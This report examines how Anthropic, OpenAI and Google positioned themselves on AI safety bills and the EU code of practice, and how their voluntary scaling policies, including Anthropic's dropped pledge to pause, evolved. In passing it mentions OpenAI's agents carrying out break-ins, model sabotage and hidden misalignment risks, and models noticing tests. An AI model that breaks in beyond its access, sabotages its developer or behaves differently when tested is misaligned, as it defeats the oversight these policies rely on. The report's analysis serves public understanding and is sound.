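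SB 53 resembles the first half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Developers write their own plans, the state punishes dishonesty about them, and incidents must usually be reported within 15 days. SB 53 leaves out the second half, a rule making developers share liability when a weak plan contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic had offered that rule as a replacement for enforcement before harm. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which had neither, though ordinary tort law still applied.

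OpenAI took no public position on SB 53, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). In an August 11 letter, four weeks before Anthropic endorsed the bill, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international safety frameworks. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 bills before state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked readers to imagine the space race if state rules had held back the transistor. The request had some effect, since the final law allows the state to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Google did not campaign on the bill under its own name, but Chamber of Progress, a trade group it belongs to, opposed it.

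New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on developers. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. Amodei now counts it among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, but the company had no public position on it for months. In June 2025, Jack Clark said Anthropic had not settled on a position, and he worried that the bill was too broad and might burden smaller companies. In November, the Future of Life Institute still listed no position for Anthropic. When Hochul signed the law, Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke favorably of it while asking for a federal one.

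Illinois's SB 315 added a requirement that outsiders verify some of what developers disclose. Amodei says Anthropic supported the bill in early 2026. OpenAI had praised it by June 2, when it was apparently still waiting to become law. That spring, OpenAI had also backed another Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for mass deaths.

Anthropic supported California's SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI clearly praised it only after it took effect. By the time of the Illinois bill, their positions were nearly the same. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was also the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on December 19, 2025. This was a small step, since the law required every large developer to have a plan two weeks later.

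### Europe's code of practice

The strictest rules that these companies have accepted are probably European. The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for meeting them. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to assess its most capable models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, and to report to the EU's AI Office. It also agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges those risks acceptable, but it sets the criteria itself, so the code is not a license.

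Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed that summer, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing was voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way, so signing mostly makes it easier to show compliance.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of about $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be roughly $2 billion, or 2,000 times SB 53's maximum for a violation. None of the three developers left the European market, though they would have had good reason to if they believed that penalties on this scale would ruin them.

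TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the previous year to soften the draft AI Act. The company opposed treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, which would have brought much heavier duties. A month before that report, Altman had told senators that he favored licensing. He may have meant both, since a license for a future superhuman system is compatible with light rules for GPT-3. But lawmakers were already negotiating the rules OpenAI wanted to relax, while no bill proposed the licensing Altman supported.

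### A floor or a ceiling?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, without putting any federal rules in their place. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times on June 5, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. Seven weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. Another attempt at a ban stalled in December.

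In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add the federal evaluations described earlier, and then preempt state laws aimed at "the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because the federal law would be modeled on state laws. It is a much better offer than the 2025 ban, since developers would accept binding rules in exchange for having only one set of them.

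The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress can preempt state laws immediately, while the federal evaluations depend on methods that do not exist yet. SB 53 is already in force, so preempting it too early would leave developers with fewer duties than they have today. The phrase "the same frontier safety risks" would also need a precise definition, or courts might spend years working out which state laws still apply.

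Lehane (2026) followed in July with *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, which advised states to pass laws that mirror one another until Congress acts, built on safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" and thought states should not run technical reviews that federal experts could do better. He also distanced OpenAI from the other provisions in the three laws, describing them as things legislators add to win votes.

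The three laws give a reason not to freeze the rules. Lehane praises Illinois for requiring independent verification, which California had not done. Illinois could add this requirement because nothing stopped it from going further than California. If Congress had adopted the California law in 2025 and preempted other state laws, independent verification, one of the three elements that OpenAI now calls essential, might not exist anywhere in American law.

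Amodei took the opposite view in November 2026. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that federal law should "primarily" set a minimum, "a floor rather than a ceiling", and leave states able to pass stricter rules in "most areas". "Primarily" and "most areas" allow for some preemption, and he did not say in which areas he would accept it. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier safety but would accept federal preemption on more ordinary matters, such as deepfakes and content labels.

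This disagreement bears on the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan that may advance and would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Lehane called it a productive step forward with many provisions worthy of support. By Amodei's standard, the preemption is a ceiling for as long as it lasts, and three years is a long time in a field where he thinks policy was already a year behind. It is unclear whether Anthropic has taken a formal position on the draft.

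### Bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is closer to the pessimists' program than any of these bills. Reason magazine reported in November that the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress.

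It is unclear whether any of the four developers has formally responded to either proposal, but their other statements make support unlikely. Amodei again rejected stopping or pausing about two months after Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, and offered his own principles for legislation instead. OpenAI has said that governments should decide the pace of AI, which would allow Congress to choose a ban, but its own proposals contain nothing like one. Safe Superintelligence was founded to build superintelligence, which the bill would prohibit.

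A ban on recursive self-improvement is closer to Anthropic's position, since Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent the extreme form of it. But his waiting period would end after a few months unless an agency extended it, while a ban would presumably not expire. OpenAI would find a broad ban much harder to accept, because an automated AI researcher is one of its main goals and, in its blueprint, it asks the government to measure progress toward self-improvement rather than forbid it.

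A developer's silence about a bill of this kind is weak evidence of where the developer stands. Companies rarely spend effort on bills they expect to fail, and publicly attacking this one would have been awkward for executives who had been warning of extinction. The companies' response would be stronger evidence if a committee scheduled a vote.

### How far does this record show sincerity?

The table shows each developer's position on the main measures. Safe Superintelligence has no column because it appears to have taken no public position on any of them.

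| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Sought changes, then gave cautious approval | Opposed | Opposed |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed, with reservations |
| Blocking state laws (2025) | Opposed | Sought it | Sought it |
| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Supported before passage | No position before passage; later praised it | No clear position; its trade group opposed |
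| RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | No position until about the signing, then favorable | Favorable at the signing | No clear position |
| SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Praised by June 2026 | No clear position |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Unclear | Broadly favorable | Unclear |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

An act is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been less likely to do it. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to want binding rules for safety or to want only the reputation for supporting them. A sincere company might have a 90% chance of endorsing SB 53. An insincere one might have a 60% chance, since Anthropic had already published the kind of safety plan the law requires and the law would make careless rivals do the same. The endorsement then raises the probability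 of sincerity from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5). If a sincere company would take a step that required more sacrifice half the time and an insincere one only 10% of the time, that step would raise the probability from 50% to 83%.

These numbers are invented, but they help classify the developers' actions. Publishing a plan and endorsing SB 53 required little sacrifice. Opposing the 2025 ban on state laws required more, because it put Anthropic at odds with much of its industry and the White House. OpenAI may have opposed SB 1047 because it sincerely preferred federal rules or because it wanted no rules. Its acceptance of mandatory federal testing in 2026 makes the first explanation more likely than it looked in 2024, although the test it accepted cannot block a release.

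Anthropic probably believed what it wrote about SB 1047, but its letters still helped remove the state's power to fine a company for an inadequate plan before anyone was hurt. A pessimist choosing which developer to support should care at least as much about that result as about Anthropic's sincerity. The public record contains letters and endorsements but few private meetings, and a company can stay quiet while a trade association opposes a bill for it.

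### Where the money went

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from less than $300,000 each in 2023. These totals exclude state lobbying on California's SB 1047, and they don't show which side the companies took on any issue.

In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back Leading the Future, a political committee that began with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports a single light national standard over separate state laws. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump committee, according to federal election filings. This was their own money, so it is evidence of Brockman's preferences and only indirectly of OpenAI's.

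Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. TechCrunch reported that month that the group was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act in the New York legislature who was running for Congress. Leading the Future paid for advertisements against him.

Anthropic's donation is better evidence of its views on regulation than its letters on SB 1047, because it spent money to help a legislator who had written a binding law that it had been slow to back. The donation shows that Anthropic wanted more regulation than Brockman's committee did. But that law, the RAISE Act, requires disclosure and incident reports, so the donation doesn't show whether Anthropic would pay to elect a candidate who wanted to stop it from training its next model.

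## What did the companies' own safety policies promise about stopping?

Unlike a law, a scaling policy binds only the company that writes it. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, which came close to the halt that pessimists want from government. It removed that promise in February 2026.

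### From a dangerous ability to a pause

A scaling policy is a set of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability (the capability threshold), tests its models for it, lists the safeguards a model with that ability needs, and decides what to do if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's rule on biological weapons is an example.

A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic runs quick tests of a model's biological knowledge and has also supported a long trial in a working laboratory.

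The timing of the tests also matters, because a model can become dangerous between them. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to test a model whenever its effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the danger level, so a model that barely passed could not reach that level within the fourfold growth allowed before the next test. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because it did not think the science of testing was mature enough to measure one.

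A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Classifiers, which are smaller AI programs, check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Outside testers earn rewards for finding ways around the classifiers. Security controls protect the model's weights from theft.

Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies allowed it to use temporary measures that gave the same assurance if the safeguards were not ready. If those measures were inadequate, the policies said Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers and offer a weaker one. It would delete the weights if it could not secure them, and would not train a model of equal or greater ability until it could.

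Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could no longer rule this out, so it added them as a precaution.

### How firm was the pledge?

Anthropic committed in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to make them safe. Version 2.0 kept the commitment, according to *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

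Anthropic's pledge had an escape clause from the start, and Williams and Freund trace how it changed. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could do so if any developer, including an ordinary commercial rival, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate.

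Anthropic could also amend the policy, and it did so at convenient moments. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14, eight days before it first applied ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger was a trick that let large numbers of people get past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but Anthropic still lowered the standard just before it had to meet it.

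### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally."

The difference is clearest at a higher threshold, for models that help create new kinds of biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. This would probably require security meant to stop hackers working for governments, about level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organization. On its own, Anthropic promises only to extend protections like ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to warn policymakers about the most worrying threats. It could therefore release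 a model that crossed the threshold without level 4 security, whereas under the old policy inadequate safeguards were a reason to stop.

Version 3.3, in May, redefined this threshold to require more ability from the model but less damage. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, but the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19's.

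An appendix on competitors replaces the general pledge. It lists two situations in which Anthropic will delay development or release as needed. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

One case is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Competitors would catch up during the delay, so a company four months ahead would be free to continue in less than four months, whether or not it had solved the safety problem.

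The other case in which Anthropic must delay is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs. This duty would not apply if even one of those competitors could not show that the risk was contained.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard a rival has adopted, if it can do so at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.

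Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now begins with looser safeguards and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind. The two rules would give the same result if everyone knew what every developer was doing. When Anthropic cannot tell, the new rule lets it continue, whereas the old one kept the strict safeguards in place.

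### Reports in place of a pause

Version 3 requires more disclosure from Anthropic. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report on its released models and its riskiest internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are not "hard commitments", and grade its own progress.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how detailed these documents can be. Its argument that models are unlikely to sabotage the company rests on eight main claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". The listed limitations include that models may notice tests more often than the company thinks.

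If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, it can still justify continuing by pointing to its small marginal contribution. Suppose a rival's unprotected model already gives a terrorist group a 5% chance of success, and Anthropic's model would raise it to 5.1%. Anthropic's contribution is 0.1 percentage points, but every developer could call its own contribution small in this way while the public faced the full 5.1%. Anthropic must therefore report both the total risk and its own contribution, describe how its safeguards compare with those of competitors, and say what it did to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve any report that relies heavily on this argument.

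An outside expert must review any risk report that covers highly capable models and is redacted so heavily that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees an almost complete version and publishes an assessment. Since April the trust has been able to approve the reviewers and request extra reviews. But in July Anthropic stopped promising the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted version.

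### Were Anthropic's reasons good enough?

On the day of the change, Anthropic (2026) explained why it had rewritten the policy. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. A single company probably also could not implement some of the higher-level safeguards alone. RAND describes its level 5 security as "currently not possible".

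The last reason explains why Anthropic could not promise to build the safeguards, but the old policy allowed it to fail as long as it then stopped. The ambiguity of the tests is also a weak reason, because in 2025 Anthropic handled the same ambiguity by adding safeguards as a precaution. Washington's reluctance mattered more in February than later in the year, since by November Amodei was proposing a law that would let the government block training.

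The familiar argument against a careful developer pausing alone is that the least careful ones would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic conceded in the new policy that this situation had "not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge in anticipation of a conflict with its rivals, even though the existing escape clause already covered one.

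Williams and Freund report a further reason for the change. A company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's record makes the worry plausible. On February 10 it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research, but that ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write a full case that it had addressed misalignment risks. Two weeks later, version 3 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, so it was not hiding the issue.

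### Reactions to the change

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly, fearing that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A real pause would also have warned the public more credibly than a report in which a company calls the risk too high and justifies going ahead.

They became more positive about Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause after studying it more closely. They had never thought a pause very likely, and Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and that the last was the most honest. They suggest promises Anthropic could still make alone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. They add that, by its own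 logic, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation, which it began to do a few months later.

People who had relied on the pledge were angrier. In a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, one of them wrote that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to one so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. According to the commenter, the employees urged outsiders to hold Anthropic to the promise and never said that it depended on other companies. Another commenter said that people had chosen careers because of the pledge.

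Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. But he said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others did not follow. He told critics that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. A commenter replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

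Karnofsky is right about the text, which included an escape clause and the power to amend. But many people did believe what the critics say they believed, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct that belief. Employees' assurances would have mattered most to a pessimist deciding whether to work at Anthropic, who needed to know what the company would do under pressure and had little other evidence.

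### What did OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of danger. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, which is close to Anthropic's lower threshold. OpenAI may not release such a model without adequate safeguards. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. This is the clearest instruction to stop in any of the three policies.

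OpenAI may loosen its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admit the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This is a fourth option that Williams and Freund did not consider for Anthropic, in which a company keeps its pledge to stop but allows an exception under strict, public conditions.

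The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, said the company would put development or deployment on hold if safeguards were not ready, or take other steps to keep models from reaching its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, unprotected. Under the September 2025 version, a company body must accept a safety case before a model at a threshold goes on general release, and for some models before large-scale use inside the company. Google DeepMind also warns that it may not follow the framework if other developers do not adopt similar protections. It does not specify what would trigger such a departure or promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of less careful developers.

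| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Report the risk; delay only in the two situations described above | No release at High; no further development at Critical | No general release without an accepted safety case |
| Rivals are careless | No duty to delay | May loosen safeguards on three conditions | May not follow the framework |
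| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve some reports | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have revised their terms since. All three companies also signed a broader pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They and other developers promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, and no signatory appears to have withdrawn from it.

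### Have the policies ever stopped anything?

The policies have restricted how people can use models. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers block some questions about biology, and OpenAI added similar protections in July 2025 when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology under its safety framework. The same month, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests, since it could not recall the weights after release. It released the model only weeks later, in August, after concluding that even a version deliberately trained for misuse would fall short of the framework's High threshold.

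It is harder to find a case where a published threshold stopped a training run. OpenAI's two-week suspension in the summer of 2026 followed the break-ins by its agents. It is unclear whether OpenAI was applying its rule for Critical models when it paused for longer in September.

Critics have also accused all three companies of breaking their promises. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to several lapses in its policy's first year. One set of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set lacked a sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then made the policy more flexible, extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

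In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework then called for safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act alone for long periods. The dispute was over the meaning of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI itself got to decide. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul pledge.

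### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend on its threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets that threshold at the point where either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could plausibly account for much of a doubling in the rate of progress, meaning two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

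The July revision, Version 3.4, made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, compared progress only with what the company would expect without AI's help. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without such help. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, but AI kept it steady, the April rule might have counted this as a doubling, while the July rule does not. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress might just continue at the same rate.

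Outside reviewers then found that Anthropic was very near the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation the unpublished figures imply progress at 1.97 times the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

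On November 10 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet it. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Zinner found no separate public announcement.

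Outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk.

Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI check the logs, test its models' alignment systematically, and submit heavily redacted risk reports to outside review. It does not by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. One duty to slow down applies only if Anthropic is in the lead and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, and Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The other applies only if there is strong evidence that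 all rivals are careful, which would be hard to reconcile with his calls for a law to restrain them. Probably neither duty applies, although Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

### Who can waive what remains?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can go ahead. The officer also settles questions about how to interpret the policy. The company's own executives therefore assess the evidence that would trigger a delay.

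They can also propose changes to the policy. The board must approve these changes but only has to consult the trust, and a change can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the trust has the right to elect most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the same filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders could sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they had held at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year. Sharma asks who could insist on a delay that the chief executive opposes, which is not clear from the policy.

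California's SB 53 is unlikely to fill the gap. Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance document, so the state would probably judge the company by that document and not by its scaling policy.

Since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that the appendix does not cover. In November Anthropic held new advanced models back from general release and delayed its next pretraining run. Version 1.0 would have required similar steps. In the essay that announced them, Amodei wrote that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's policy did not require it to pause, so it can resume without changing the policy or asking for a waiver.

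## Were those policies offered in place of binding limits?

Since 2023, critics have accused AI companies of publishing scaling policies to keep governments from imposing limits. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy makes the accusation more serious, because a policy that a company can change by itself is a poor replacement for a law.

The accusation combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The people who designed the policies may have meant them to replace law, companies may have used them to argue against particular bills, and the policies may have reduced the demand for binding limits, regardless of intent. The designers' publications are good evidence of their intentions, and letters to lawmakers show how companies used the policies. The effect on demand is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows what governments would have done if no company had published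 a policy.

### What did the designers want?

The idea of a scaling policy came from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set it out a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. METR hoped such policies would attract both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop when dangerous abilities appeared and continue when they did not, so the two groups would not have to agree on how dangerous AI was.

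METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and wrote, "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future." According to a footnote, METR edited this paragraph a month after publication, partly to answer readers who worried that people would see the policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global one. METR's advice on escape clauses has more substance. It says a developer should exhaust its other options, including "advocating intensively for regulatory action", before it keeps going because its rivals are reckless. The developer should also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. A company that followed this advice would be asking for binding regulation at the point when its voluntary policy had failed.

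In October 2023, three people who had worked on the policies explained how those policies related to a pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, described the most detailed path to one in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Companies would promise to stop at set levels of capability, and governments would then turn those promises into law, ideally with stronger conditions. Eventually, a company whose model might be able to seize control would have to show that it understood the model well enough to rule out deception. Until it could, the law would block it from going further. Hubinger left the details of that test blank because nobody knew how to run it. Researchers could measure a model's capabilities but could not reliably establish what it would try to do.

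Hubinger used this path to argue against campaigning for an immediate pause. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition for ending it in mind, so they should campaign to get that condition into the policies. He sympathized with people who wanted a permanent stop but thought it unrealistic, because companies and governments give up possible future gains more easily than present ones. In early 2025, a reviewer of the essay thought its title was wrong about voluntary policies, though it might be roughly right about policies enforced by international regulation. The reviewer no longer saw a likely path to such regulation in time. Hubinger replied that he had stressed the government's role about as strongly as he could.

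Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite, was more alarmed. In *We're Not Ready* he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and on roughly the current course. If it were up to him, the world would pause at once, under global regulation that covered chips and algorithms as well as training. He thought even a US-only moratorium above a compute threshold would probably be good if the public broadly supported it. But he thought a pause that rested on executive orders, which the next president might cancel, would be worse than none. He favored scaling policies because people who disagreed about the danger might still agree that certain findings would justify a pause. "RSPs alone are not enough," he wrote, and he expected regulation to be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. Karnofsky disclosed that he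 was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This gave him a reason to prefer scaling policies to a pause, so his public support for a pause is fairly strong evidence of what he believed.

METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made regulation harder. He believed that a government that shared his view of the risk should already be requiring better safeguards before anyone trained a larger model, and that it might also limit how fast training compute could grow. These proposals come close to licensing and a compute cap that rises over time.

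Christiano guessed that very good policies, well implemented, could cut the risk from AI development about tenfold. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, they would reduce it to 1%, and even a perfect global halt could remove only the remaining percentage point. He therefore thought the policies could deliver most of the benefit of a halt, though he accepted that a company imposing a 1% risk of extinction was hardly "responsible". His estimate assumes that the policies stop a company whose safeguards fall short. He praised Anthropic's first policy partly for its promise to define the next safety level in advance, a promise the company dropped in March 2025.

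The designers' published views therefore contradict the claim that they meant the policies to replace law. They did, however, offer them in place of an immediate pause. Hubinger openly asked people who wanted such a pause to campaign for scaling policies instead, and Karnofsky called the policies a compromise with people who did not share his views. For a pessimist who wanted a halt in 2023, this was a real substitution, even if the designers were sincere. This conclusion could change if someone promised, in the drafts that METR and Anthropic exchanged before September 2023, that the policies would prevent legislation.

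### What did the critics fear?

Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies, argued in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* that the policies skipped the first step of risk management, deciding how much risk is acceptable. He gave the example of the US nuclear regulator, which expects a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below about 1 in 10,000 a year. Anthropic's policy listed dangerous abilities and the safeguards each required, but set no such number. A company could therefore follow its policy fully without showing that the remaining risk was acceptable to the public.

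Campos objected to the policies' name, which he wanted to change to "Voluntary Safety Commitments", and to the prospect of governments copying them into law, but not to companies making promises. He proposed that each policy begin by admitting that it could not be shown to be sufficient, and point to another document describing the regulation the company thought would be. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it began publishing recommendations for the whole industry beside its own commitments, but the same revision removed its pledge to stop.

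In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe accused supporters of the policies of dishonesty in a post called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had been asking investors and politicians to support a stop. They reported that people kept telling them there was an acceptable way to continue scaling, and that most of the AI safety community preferred it. They also wrote that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that METR had described its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. That phrase is not in METR's edited page.

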